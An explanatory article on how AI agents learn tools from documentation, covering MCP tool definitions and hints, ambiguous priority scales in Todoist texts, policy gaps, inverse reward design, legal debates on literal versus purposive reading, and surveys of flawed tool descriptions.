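# Tool documentation as a specification: how AI agents read it and how they misread it

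## How an AI agent learns what its tools do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool is software that the model can trigger, such as a web search, a database query, or a function that sends an email. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out.

An AI agent often can't read a tool's source code or ask the person who wrote it, as a programmer could. It learns what the tool does mainly from natural-language text, supplemented by what it learned about similar tools in training and by what the tool returns. Tool documentation is all the text from which an agent can learn what a tool does and how to use it, from a one-line description to a long reference page. The agent's understanding of a tool therefore depends heavily on how well this text is written and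 how well the agent reads it.

### One tool call, step by step

The common format for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic first proposed. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the industry standard. Although this is the originator's own assessment, usage supports it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits and includes endorsements from Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

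MCP divides the work between two programs. A server offers tools. A client, which is part of the application that runs the agent, talks to servers on the model's behalf. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant page of the specification, is a weather service, and a call to it goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one. The weather tool has the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema with one required parameter, `location`, a piece of text glossed as "City name or zip code".
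2. The client puts these definitions into the model's context, the text the model has before it as it writes, together with the user's request.
3. The model chooses a tool. Nobody has scripted the choice; the model matches the request against the names and descriptions.
4. The model fills in the parameters, in this case `location` with "New York".
5. The client sends the call and the server runs it. The application may first show the call to the user, and the specification recommends, without requiring it, that a human can always refuse.
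6. The server returns a result, here a temperature of 72°F under partly cloudy skies. The client adds it to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

That definition doesn't specify the unit of temperature. The model learns that it is Fahrenheit only from the result, and a second weather tool on the same page reports in Celsius. This omission does little harm because the result includes the unit with the number. Omissions about parameters are worse because the model has to choose their values before it sees any result.

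If a call contains a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, the server should return an error message that the client passes on to the model. In the specification's example, the server rejects a departure date with a message that says the date must be in the future and gives today's date. Such a message supplements the tool's documentation after a call has failed, and a model can usually use it to correct the call. But the model gets this message only when the tool rejects a call. If the tool accepts a wrong call, the failure is silent, and nothing prompts the model or the user to check it.

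The way agents load tool definitions is changing. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that definitions, user messages and tool results share the same limited context, and that an agent connected to many servers can fill it before finishing its task. The paper studies an alternative in which the agent waits for the user's request, loads only the definitions it needs, and writes one program that calls the tools. The MCP maintainers plan a similar approach, called progressive discovery, so that clients need not load a server's full catalogue at the start. Loading definitions on demand saves space, but the agent has to judge that a definition is worth loading before it can use it.

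### Description, schema and hints

Take a simple to-do list tool, invented for illustration:

```json
{
  "name": "create_task",
  "description": "Create a task in the user's task list.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "priority": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 4,
        "description": "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4."
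      }
    },
    "required": ["title"]
  }
}
```

The free text in this definition, including the short gloss on the parameter, is the description. The rest of `inputSchema` is the schema, the machine-readable part that lists parameters, their types and sometimes their allowed values. The `minimum` and `maximum` lines form a machine-checkable constraint, because software can reject a priority of 5 without understanding what a priority is. If the author deleted those two lines and kept the sentence that states the limit, it would become a prose-only constraint, which works only if the reader follows it.

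According to the official Python library of the Model Context Protocol, a tool's schema may use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, including those for conditions such as "if this parameter has that value, then another must be present". But no keyword defines what a number means. The schema above excludes 5 but doesn't specify whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent. An author can replace the integers with named values whose meaning is clear, such as `urgent` and `low`. Otherwise the meaning has to go into the description, which is optional, so a definition with only a name and a schema is valid. The library's comment on the description field compares it to a "hint" to the model.

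MCP also lets a server's author attach four yes-or-no labels, called hints, to a tool. They mainly help the client decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the author leaves it out | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite, not only add | true | Show a warning first |
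| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside parties, as a web search does | true | Treat the output with suspicion |

By default, a tool without labels counts as one that may change or destroy things and reach the outside world. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that are not read-only.

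Under the current specification, clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the Python library's notes add that they are not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, recount the argument behind that rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it, based on the information it has about the server. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang also concede that many servers ship without labels, that clients differ in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults, and that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. They argue that anyone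 who needs a guarantee should get it from sandboxing or network controls.

Even accurate and complete labels cover only a few questions about a tool. For `create_task`, the right labels would be "not read-only" and "not destructive". These would help a client decide whether to interrupt the user, but they would not clarify what priority 1 means.

### The longer texts

Tool definitions are short because every word takes up context, so more detail is kept in other documents. The reference pages for an API (the set of requests that a service accepts) list each field and its behaviour, and an agent can open them with a search or browsing tool. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of job, and the agent loads it when such a job comes up. A repository instruction file is stored with a project's source code and describes for coding agents how the project works.

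A policy document contains natural-language rules on when an agent may use its tools, such as a shop's rules on which orders its support agent may refund. The refund tool will run even on orders the rules exclude, so an agent that knows how the tool works can still break the policy.

The people who write these texts often don't maintain the tool. An outsider can publish a skill file for a service, and the service can change the next week without their knowledge.

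### A specification that is also a prompt

A language model can consult a tool's description for facts, as a human reader would, but the description is also part of the input from which the model generates its next words. Rewording it can therefore change the model's behaviour even when the facts stay the same. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) call these two roles requirement-like specification and prompt-like instruction in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*.

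Tool documentation is both a specification, which can be checked for accuracy against the tool, and a prompt, which is judged by whether it works. The sentence "Always try this tool first" contains no fact about the tool's behaviour, yet it may well change which tool the model picks. An accurate paragraph on rate limits may not change the model's calls at all. An author who keeps rewording a description until the agent passes some test is improving the prompt, and can make the specification less accurate without noticing.

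Often one sentence in a tool's description both states a fact about the software and influences the model's choices. For tools that store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the MCP specification advises putting the retention rule in the description of the tool that creates the basket. The model can then take into account that baskets expire after, for example, 24 hours of inactivity when it decides whether to create one.

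### Which end of the scale is urgent?

Suppose a user asks an agent to add "renew passport" to a task list with the highest priority, but the documentation describes priority only as an integer from 1 to 4, without specifying which end is highest. Both 1 and 4 pass the schema, and the tool will report success for either. If the agent picks the wrong one, the task goes to the bottom of the list.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API reference for Todoist, a widely used to-do application, and two MCP servers for it are inconsistent about priority, with the highest being 1 in some places and 4 in others. Other texts about Todoist differ in the same way. A client library's note on pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for the Go programming language, lists 1 as the lowest priority and 4 as urgent, and warns that the application displays them the other way round. ClawHub's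 *Todoist v1 API Reference*, a skill file for agents, also runs from 1 (normal) to 4 (urgent). gptme's *Todoist MCP Integration*, a lesson file for another agent, uses labels, with `p1` as the urgent one.

One MCP server for Todoist uses two opposite priority scales. Its code, in *priority-mapper.ts* on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, accepts a priority from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest) and subtracts it from 5 before sending it to Todoist, where 4 is highest. The project's instruction file, also on Glama, gives the first scale. The one-line description of the server's task-creation tool, in Glama's *Todoist MCP Server*, lists priority as an optional field but doesn't specify whether 1 or 4 is highest.

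Each of these texts may be correct about its own interface, but an agent can make mistakes when it applies a fact from one interface to another. If an agent learned from the skill file that 4 is urgent and then used the converting server, it would send 4 for an urgent task. The server would convert that to 1, and Todoist would store the task at the lowest priority.

### Text defects and misreadings

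A text defect is a fault in the documentation itself. There are four kinds, and the priority field can have any of them.

- The text is ambiguous if it addresses the question and supports more than one answer. "Priorities run from 1 to 4 in order of importance" could mean that the most important comes first, or that importance rises with the number.
- It is incomplete if it leaves the question out. "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4" is true and clear, and contains nothing about direction.
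- It is contradictory if two passages about the same tool cannot both be right, as when the description has 1 as the highest and the reference page has 4. The Todoist texts contradict each other in this sense only where they describe the same interface.
- It is outdated if it was right once and the tool has since changed.

A careful reader can find an ambiguity, a gap or a contradiction by reading alone, but can recognize an outdated sentence only by checking it against a newer text or the tool itself. MCP offers some protection against outdated tool definitions. A server can notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, and it can state how long a client may keep a stored copy, which is five minutes in the specification's weather example. A skill file copied to a user's machine has no such mechanism.

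A misreading is a fault on the other side: an action that conflicts with documentation which did settle the question. Where the documentation leaves the question open, the agent falls back on its default, meaning whatever it does when the text does not decide, and a bad outcome is then not a misreading. Outcomes alone do not separate the cases. Suppose the user wants the highest priority, and on the running service that is 4:

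| What the documentation contains | Agent sends | Task stored as | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An integer from 1 to 4" | 1 | lowest | Text defect; the default was wrong |
| "An integer from 1 to 4" | 4 | highest | Text defect; the default happened to fit |
| "4 is the highest" | 1 | lowest | Misreading |
| "1 is the highest", true until an update | 1 | lowest | Text defect, read correctly |
| "1 is the highest", true until an update | 4 | highest | Misreading that happened to help |

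In three of these rows, the passport ends up at the bottom of the list, but the agent misread the description in only one of them. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding half a sentence can fix an incomplete description, while a model that ignores a clear one needs better training or a stricter schema. Attackers also hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions, but the defects and misreadings discussed here involve descriptions written in good faith.

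The diagnosis gets harder when the documentation is spread over several places. Suppose the description gives only the range, and a reference page that the agent could find with one search adds that 4 is the highest. The documentation as a whole then settles the question, so an agent that sends 1 without looking has acted against it, even though every sentence in the agent's context was compatible with what it did.

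## What would count as a faithful reading

Deciding whether an agent has misread its documentation requires knowing what a faithful reading would have been. A reading can be faithful to the wording, to what the writer meant, or to what the tool does. These usually agree, but they differ when the writer makes a slip, has a false belief about the tool, or writes a rule that covers more than the cases they had in mind.

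### Wording, intent and behaviour

The priority field can illustrate each of these differences. In the invented cases below, the tool accepts any integer from 1 to 4, and 4 is the highest priority on the running service.

| Situation | Value that fits the wording | Value that fits the writer's intent | Value that works on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants "renew passport" at the highest priority. The author meant to type "4 is the highest" but typed "1 is the highest". | 1 | 4 | 4 |
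| The user wants the same. The author wrote "1 is the highest" and believed it, but an update has since reversed the scale. | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The user names no priority. The description reads "Use 4 for anything with a deadline". The author was thinking of deadlines this week, and the passport expires in two years. | 4 | Less than 4 | Any |

A careful reader might catch the typing slip, for instance if an example in the same definition sends 4 for an emergency. The reader can learn of the update only from a newer text or the tool itself, because the definition matches the author's mistaken belief.

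Trying the tool doesn't help with the deadline rule, which regulates how people use the software and doesn't describe what it does. So the right standard depends on the sentence. If a sentence describes the tool, a faithful reading matches the tool's behaviour, and the wording and the writer's intent are both evidence of that behaviour. If a sentence regulates use, a faithful reading matches what the responsible person or organisation wants, and the wording is evidence of that.

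Intent has two layers. The author in the update case meant to say that 1 is the highest, and also wanted urgent tasks at the top of the list. After the update, satisfying these two intentions requires different numbers. Lawyers call the wider aim behind a rule its purpose, and they disagree about how far a reader may act on it.

### The policy gap

For rules on use, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, turn the difference between wording and intent into a formal definition. They start from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. A policy, in their sense, is a function that takes a situation and an action and returns a verdict:

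ψ : Σ × A → {permit, deny}

Σ is the set of possible states, where a state includes the database records, the conversation so far and the system's settings. A is the set of tool calls with their arguments filled in, such as "cancel reservation R123 with a refund". A sequence of calls complies with the policy if the policy permits each call in the state in which the agent makes it.

An agent in an organisation works under two such functions. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one that follows from the written documents the agent receives. The required policy, π_req, is the one the organisation actually wants. The policy gap is the set of all state-action pairs on which they disagree:

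Gap(π_spec, π_req) = { (σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a) }

Their example is an airline rule to offer $50 in compensation if a flight is delayed and the customer requests a modification. The airline wanted to compensate anyone with a delayed flight, but whoever wrote the rule tied the payment to that request. A customer who reports a delay but is happy to keep the booking gets no payment under the written rule, although the airline wants to pay. This state together with the action "pay $50" therefore belongs to the gap.

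An agent can then fail in two ways. In an execution failure, it breaks the written rule, perhaps because it overlooked a clause or planned badly. This corresponds to a misreading. In an alignment failure, it follows the written rule but violates the required policy, which corresponds to a correct reading of a defective text.

Choi and colleagues sort the gaps they found in customer-service rules into three classes:

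- **Ambiguous scope.** Travel insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons". The agent treats this as a complete list, while the airline meant the two reasons as examples.
- **Missing exception.** A shop allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product. The agent therefore refuses to replace a broken chair with an identical one.
- **False dependency.** The rule makes one thing depend on another when the two are independent, as with the delay and the request for a change.

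The definition is useful because it separates the quality of the text from the quality of the reader, but it treats a document as a function that returns a verdict for every pair. An ambiguous sentence doesn't supply a verdict until somebody picks a reading. A third verdict, "open", would fit better, with the agent's default deciding the open cases. The definition also doesn't distinguish permission from duty. An agent that withholds the $50 fails to do something the organisation wanted, but it makes no forbidden call. Measuring the gap also requires knowing the required policy, which organisations rarely have in written form and would give to the agent if they did.

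The same idea works for tool descriptions if we replace "permit or deny" with "what the call does". The gap is then the set of calls whose documented effect differs from their actual effect.

### Why better drafting can't close the gap

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions for an AI system to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would specify the agent's pay for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts usually impossible to write. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

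The paper is about reward functions, the numerical scores with which designers specify what a system should pursue. Its reasons for incompleteness carry over to documentation without much strain:

| Why contracts are incomplete | A counterpart in tool documentation |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The author never considered what priority a repeating task should have |
| Drafting costs effort | The author omits the direction of the scale to keep the definition short |
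| Some conditions resist exact description | "Use only for urgent tasks" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The author intends to fix the description after the first complaints |
| A third party will settle disputes | The author relies on a human to approve doubtful calls |

People manage with incomplete contracts because much of a contract is unwritten. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward function contains nothing about vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, knowing that courts, customs and the prospect of blame supply an implied term about breakage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar ability to consult norms outside the specification. They don't think designers can provide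 these norms as a fixed list. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, the mover should perhaps sacrifice the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred.

Implied terms can fill some gaps in tool documentation much better than others. The description of a to-do list tool doesn't have to include "don't delete other people's tasks", because a shared norm covers it. But no norm determines whether priority 4 is more urgent than priority 1, and the conflicting Todoist texts show that people writing about the same product use both conventions. A reader with good social sense can often fill the gaps in a policy document and still not know which way a numerical scale runs.

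In 2018 it was unclear how a machine could learn such norms. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the contract argument to language models, which absorb many signals about norms from their training data. The paper still treats the contract as unavoidably incomplete. One of its examples is a model that suggests a bar for the evening in a region where drinking is prohibited or socially unacceptable. It is a position paper that deliberately leaves out technical detail, so it supports the diagnosis more than any particular remedy.

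### A stated objective as evidence

If every specification is incomplete, an agent should treat a specification as evidence of what its author wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the terrain to contain lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. If the robot meets lava after deployment and reads the function literally, it may go straight through.

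Write w for the weights in Alice's true objective, meaning how much she values or dislikes each feature of a route, such as time on grass. Write v for the weights she put into the reward function and M for the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters in M when it pursues v. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write down v the better the resulting behaviour in M serves her true objective:

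P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

The number β measures how good a designer she is. At zero she picks weights at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this around:

P(w | v, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate objective before the robot sees v. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every set of weights v′ Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps a candidate objective from gaining probability just because all behaviour scores well under it.

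Since M contains no lava, the lava entry in φ(v) is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight in w therefore affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). The evidence equally supports two candidate objectives that differ only in how bad lava is, so their relative probability is unchanged from the prior. The robot correctly ends up confident about grass and uncertain about lava.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples candidate objectives from the result and chooses the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid in which lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally, even in a harder version where it had no lava detector and had only raw sensor readings. The tests were small, though, and the method assumes the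 candidate objectives include something close to the true one. The robot also avoids everything unfamiliar, including things Alice would have liked.

The obvious remedy is to ask the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and it selects the questions whose answers would be most informative. In the paper's test environments, this substantially outperformed inference from a single stated objective.

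Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people read language in the same way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". The listener infers the meaning that would have led a speaker to choose those words.

### Documentation as evidence

A tool's description is also something that an author chose to write, with a particular meaning and particular uses in mind. The corresponding formula is:

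P(meaning | text) ∝ P(text | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose an agent starts out 60% confident that 1 is the highest priority and 40% confident that 4 is, based on its experience with other tools. The figures below are invented, but they show how different texts should change its confidence.

| What the agent reads | Chance of this text if 1 is highest | Chance of this text if 4 is highest | New confidence that 4 is highest |
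|---|---|---|---|
| "An integer from 1 to 4" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% |
| "4 is the highest", on a current reference page | 0.01 | 0.90 | 98% |
| "4 is the highest", in an old skill file | 0.10 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Two equally reliable pages that contradict each other | 0.009 | 0.009 | 40% |

When the documentation doesn't answer a question, the agent has only its prior to rely on. A language model's prior comes largely from what it learned about similar tools in training, and its default is the action that prior leads to. Two equally reliable texts that contradict each other cancel out, which again leaves the agent with its prior. An old text is still evidence, but weaker evidence than a current one, because the tool may have changed since it was written.

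Several texts about one tool can support each other if they were written independently. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a successor to *Inverse Reward Design*, treats reward functions designed independently for different environments as separate observations of one true objective. But people who write skill files and server descriptions often copy from one another, and two pages that repeat the same mistake should count as one observation.

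Leaving out a scale's direction can also carry a little information, because an author who knows that the scale runs against readers' expectations is more likely to state its direction. If authors left out the direction for 80% of ordinary scales but only 40% of surprising ones, an omission would raise the agent's confidence in the ordinary direction from 60% to 75%. This works only if author and reader agree on which direction is ordinary, and for priority numbers they often don't.

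These sums describe how confident a good reader would be, which gives a standard for judging the agent's actual behaviour. They don't imply that a language model carries them out.

### When to act and when to check

How confident an agent needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a user wants a tidier workspace, and the agent considers a tool described as "Archive a project". The description doesn't specify whether anyone can restore an archived project. The agent is 95% confident that someone can. If it's right, the user gains a tidy workspace, worth 1 unit. If it's wrong, the user loses the project for good, which costs 100. The expected value of going ahead is:

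0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the agent shouldn't archive the project on its present information. With these stakes, archiving would be better than doing nothing only if the agent were more than 100/101, or about 99%, confident.

It can also check first, by opening the reference page, trying the tool on an empty project or asking the user. Suppose a check costs c and removes the doubt, and that the agent can then achieve the gain safely. With confidence p, gain G and loss L, checking beats acting at once whenever

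(1 − p) × (G + L) > c

For the archive tool, the left side is 0.05 × 101 = 5.05, so checking is better than archiving at once if the loss from checking is below 5.05. But checking must also be better than doing nothing, which requires that loss to be below the gain of 1. If there is no safe alternative when archiving turns out to be permanent, the agent gets the gain in only 95% of cases, and this limit falls to 0.95.

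In the passport task, by contrast, suppose a wrong priority carries a penalty of 2 units, because the user will probably notice and correct it. At 95% confidence the left side is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for interrupting, so the agent shouldn't ask. An agent that asked about every small doubt would be tiresome to use, and its users would soon approve everything without reading.

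The calculation assumes that the agent is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. If it is right only 80% of the time, the expected value of archiving is 0.8 − 20 = −19.2. MCP's default follows similar reasoning, which is to treat a tool as one that might destroy data unless its author declares otherwise.

### No vehicles in the park

Sometimes the meaning of a text is clear and the result still looks wrong. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller published opposing articles in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He argued that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. The rule plainly excludes a car, but it may or may not exclude bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

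Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that one can't tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. In his view, even the easy cases depend on purpose. We exclude a noisy car without hesitation because it would defeat any aim the rule could plausibly have, whether quiet or safety.

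Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two people. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other is a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. On a literal reading, which applies the rule as worded, a judge would convict the passenger. On a purposive reading, which applies the rule according to its aim, the judge would let the passenger go and fine the man with the blanket.

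*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) makes several distinctions that also help with documentation. In Fuller's example, patriots want to mount a military truck as a memorial in a park that bans vehicles. This is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If they had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. So words carry some meaning before anyone asks about their purpose, and the example depends on that meaning.

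Schauer also distinguishes unclear language from clear language that gives a bad answer. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a man had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but disagreed about whether to follow it. The shop's exchange rule raises the same problem when a customer brings back a broken chair, because the agent understands the rule but has to decide whether to apply it.

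Plain meaning also depends on the conventions of a community of users. Before interleague play, umpires in baseball's two major leagues used the same written rules but different conventions for what counted as a strike. Everyone within a league still knew which pitches were strikes. Similarly, "priority 1" can mean one thing in an application's menus and another in its API documentation.

Hart later conceded that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose instead of language. Schauer thinks the remaining question is whether purposive reading is a necessary part of law, as Fuller thought, or a choice a legal system can make. If it is a choice, organisations that deploy agents can make it too, and can tell their agents how to read the rules.

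### How people and models weigh text against purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions, but *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested other people's. In the first study, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs so that they wouldn't bother customers, then judged cases such as a stuffed dog, a dog in a realistic pig costume, and a dog so quiet that people could mistake it for a toy. Across the four studies, both a rule's text and its purpose influenced whether people thought someone had broken it, but the text had more influence. Conditions that favoured spontaneous answers increased the weight of moral considerations, while analytic conditions made people more literal.

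Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave similar cases to 13 language models across five experiments, and collected new judgments from 115 people for comparison. Each rule came with four kinds of case. For a rule against shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean, they were:

| Case | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
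| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Bare but very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Bare, clean feet | No | No |

The models' judgments resembled people's. Both text and purpose affected every model's judgments. This held for cases that the researchers wrote after the first group of models had finished training, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. In a follow-up with four newer models, the correlation between a model's average judgments and people's was typically about 0.9 and never below 0.77.

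The models differed in how literal they were. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the text, and in 18% to 24% of those that defeated only the purpose. Gemini Pro 1.5 was much less literal, finding a violation in 54% to 70% of the first group and 46% to 49% of the second. The ranges reflect whether the prompt mentioned a time limit or a forced pause, neither of which changed how long the model could compute. The researchers tested five models released by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most gave much the same judgments at every level of reasoning effort, but Claude Sonnet 5 became somewhat less literal as effort increased.

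Repeated answers from one model also varied less than answers from different people. If a hundred clerks apply a badly worded rule, a few will probably object, but a hundred copies of one agent may well all apply it the same way.

These experiments are good evidence that models can recognise a rule's purpose, but weaker evidence about what agents do at work. The models judged somebody else's conduct, and their mistakes had no consequences. The vignettes stated each rule's purpose, which tool documentation often omits. They also presented each rule alone. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule in isolation with their verdicts on the same rule inside a full ruleset. Depending on the model, the verdicts shifted significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the large shifts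 were on matters of style, such as "Be warm", where leniency does little harm. But a policy document is also a full ruleset, and a model that applies a refund limit strictly when tested on that rule alone may be more lenient when the limit appears alongside thirty others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the tendency to read rules broadly or narrowly also varies by rule as well as by model.

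### The case for each reading

Literal reading makes a reader predictable, so people can plan around a rule even if they disagree about its aims. Struchiner and colleagues collect further arguments from the legal literature: literal decisions take less time and fewer resources, and a judge who follows the words may make fewer mistakes overall than one who looks for the best outcome each time and often misjudges it. They also quote the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who argue that even angels would need definite rules unless they were also all-knowing, because well-meaning people disagree about what is right. Likewise, an AI agent can mean well and still not know why a shop restricts exchanges.

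Schauer also argues that a reader who may set aside the words whenever the result seems bad has the power to rewrite the rule, and may use it mistakenly. A legal system can reasonably accept some bad results in order to withhold that power from judges and officials. An organisation might make the same choice about its agents. Literal agents are easier to test before deployment, and when one produces a silly result, the organisation learns which sentence to repair.

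The best argument for purposive reading is that literal reading sometimes leads to results that nobody could have wanted. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf discussed a law against drawing blood in the streets that, read literally, applied to a surgeon performing an emergency operation. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court held that an officer who arrested a mail carrier had not broken a law against obstructing the mail. No drafter foresees every such case, so a literal reader will eventually meet one. Some instructions also have hardly any literal content to follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that principles like "good for humanity" look "so vague as to be effectively meaningless", yet language models can use them to make safer and more helpful decisions.

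The choice depends largely on how well the reader knows the rule's purpose. Replacing a broken chair with an identical one looks like common sense, and the required policy allowed it in the case Choi and colleagues describe. But another shop might have the same rule because it sends every broken item through the returns desk, where staff look for safety defects. An agent that sees one customer and one document can't tell these shops apart, so it could make the exception with complete confidence and be wrong.

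Unlike a judge, who has to decide the case, an agent can often stop and ask. If the wording is clear but the result looks absurd, it can tell a human about the conflict and let the organisation choose. This takes some time but avoids both the absurd result and an unauthorised exception. When nobody is available, following a prohibition literally is usually the safer mistake, because someone can still replace the chair tomorrow, whereas a refund or a deletion may be hard to reverse. It isn't always safer, since Pufendorf's surgeon can't wait for permission, so an agent that handles emergencies needs exceptions written in advance.

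## Surveys of published tool documentation

In 2026 several research groups counted the faults in published tool documentation. Surveys of tool descriptions, skill files and repository instruction files each found at least one fault in more than 90% of the texts. The researchers call these faults "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor quality that may or may not cause a failure. Smells include the text defects defined earlier, but also some true, clear sentences that a style guide advises authors to leave out.

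### Six parts of a good description

Hasan and colleagues took 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier benchmark studies had used. Organisations such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 of these servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. To decide what a description should contain, the researchers combined Anthropic's guidance with 15 sources that an AI research tool had found for them, including blog posts and Reddit discussions. They arrived at six components:

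| Component | What the description should supply | Tools that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Where it fails or works less well | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means, beyond its type | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
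| Examples | One or more cases of correct use | 77.9% |

Three small language models scored every component of every description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a smell. Of the tools, 97.1% had at least one smell. Official servers did no better than community ones. PayPal's invoice tool, for instance, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. Hasan and colleagues revised it on 31 May, according to Tiwari (2026), whose August post on a software vendor's blog, *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, gives the same headline numbers.

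Some of the 56% with an unclear purpose failed narrowly. An Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of about 2.7, so it failed by one point from one model. A score of 3 requires only a basic explanation, without details of behaviour or output. The three models agreed well on five components and moderately on examples, but this shows only that they applied the rubric in similar ways. Hasan and colleagues defend using models as judges because models are the readers of these descriptions, which is a fair reason to ask a model whether a description is clear. But the judges rated the text without using the tool, and a model can find a description thin and still call the tool correctly.

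A checklist can identify what a description lacks, but not whether the rest is true. Suppose the description of a to-do list tool lists 1 as the highest priority and includes a worked example, but the running service treats 4 as the highest. This description would probably score better than one that gave only the range of priority values, yet an agent that trusted it would assign the wrong priority to every urgent task. By contrast, a clock tool with no parameters and the description "Returns the current time in UTC" would lose points for length, although there is little to add.

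### Why nearly every file fails

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) surveyed skill files in *From Anatomy to Smells*, using a longer checklist, and found even fewer clean texts. They started with a marketplace of 133,149 skills, kept popular ones in English, and took one from each repository, which left 238 files. They collected 26 pieces of advice from 29 online sources, following the majority where sources disagreed, and defined a smell as a failure to follow one of them. Only one file had no smells, and the average file had 10.5.

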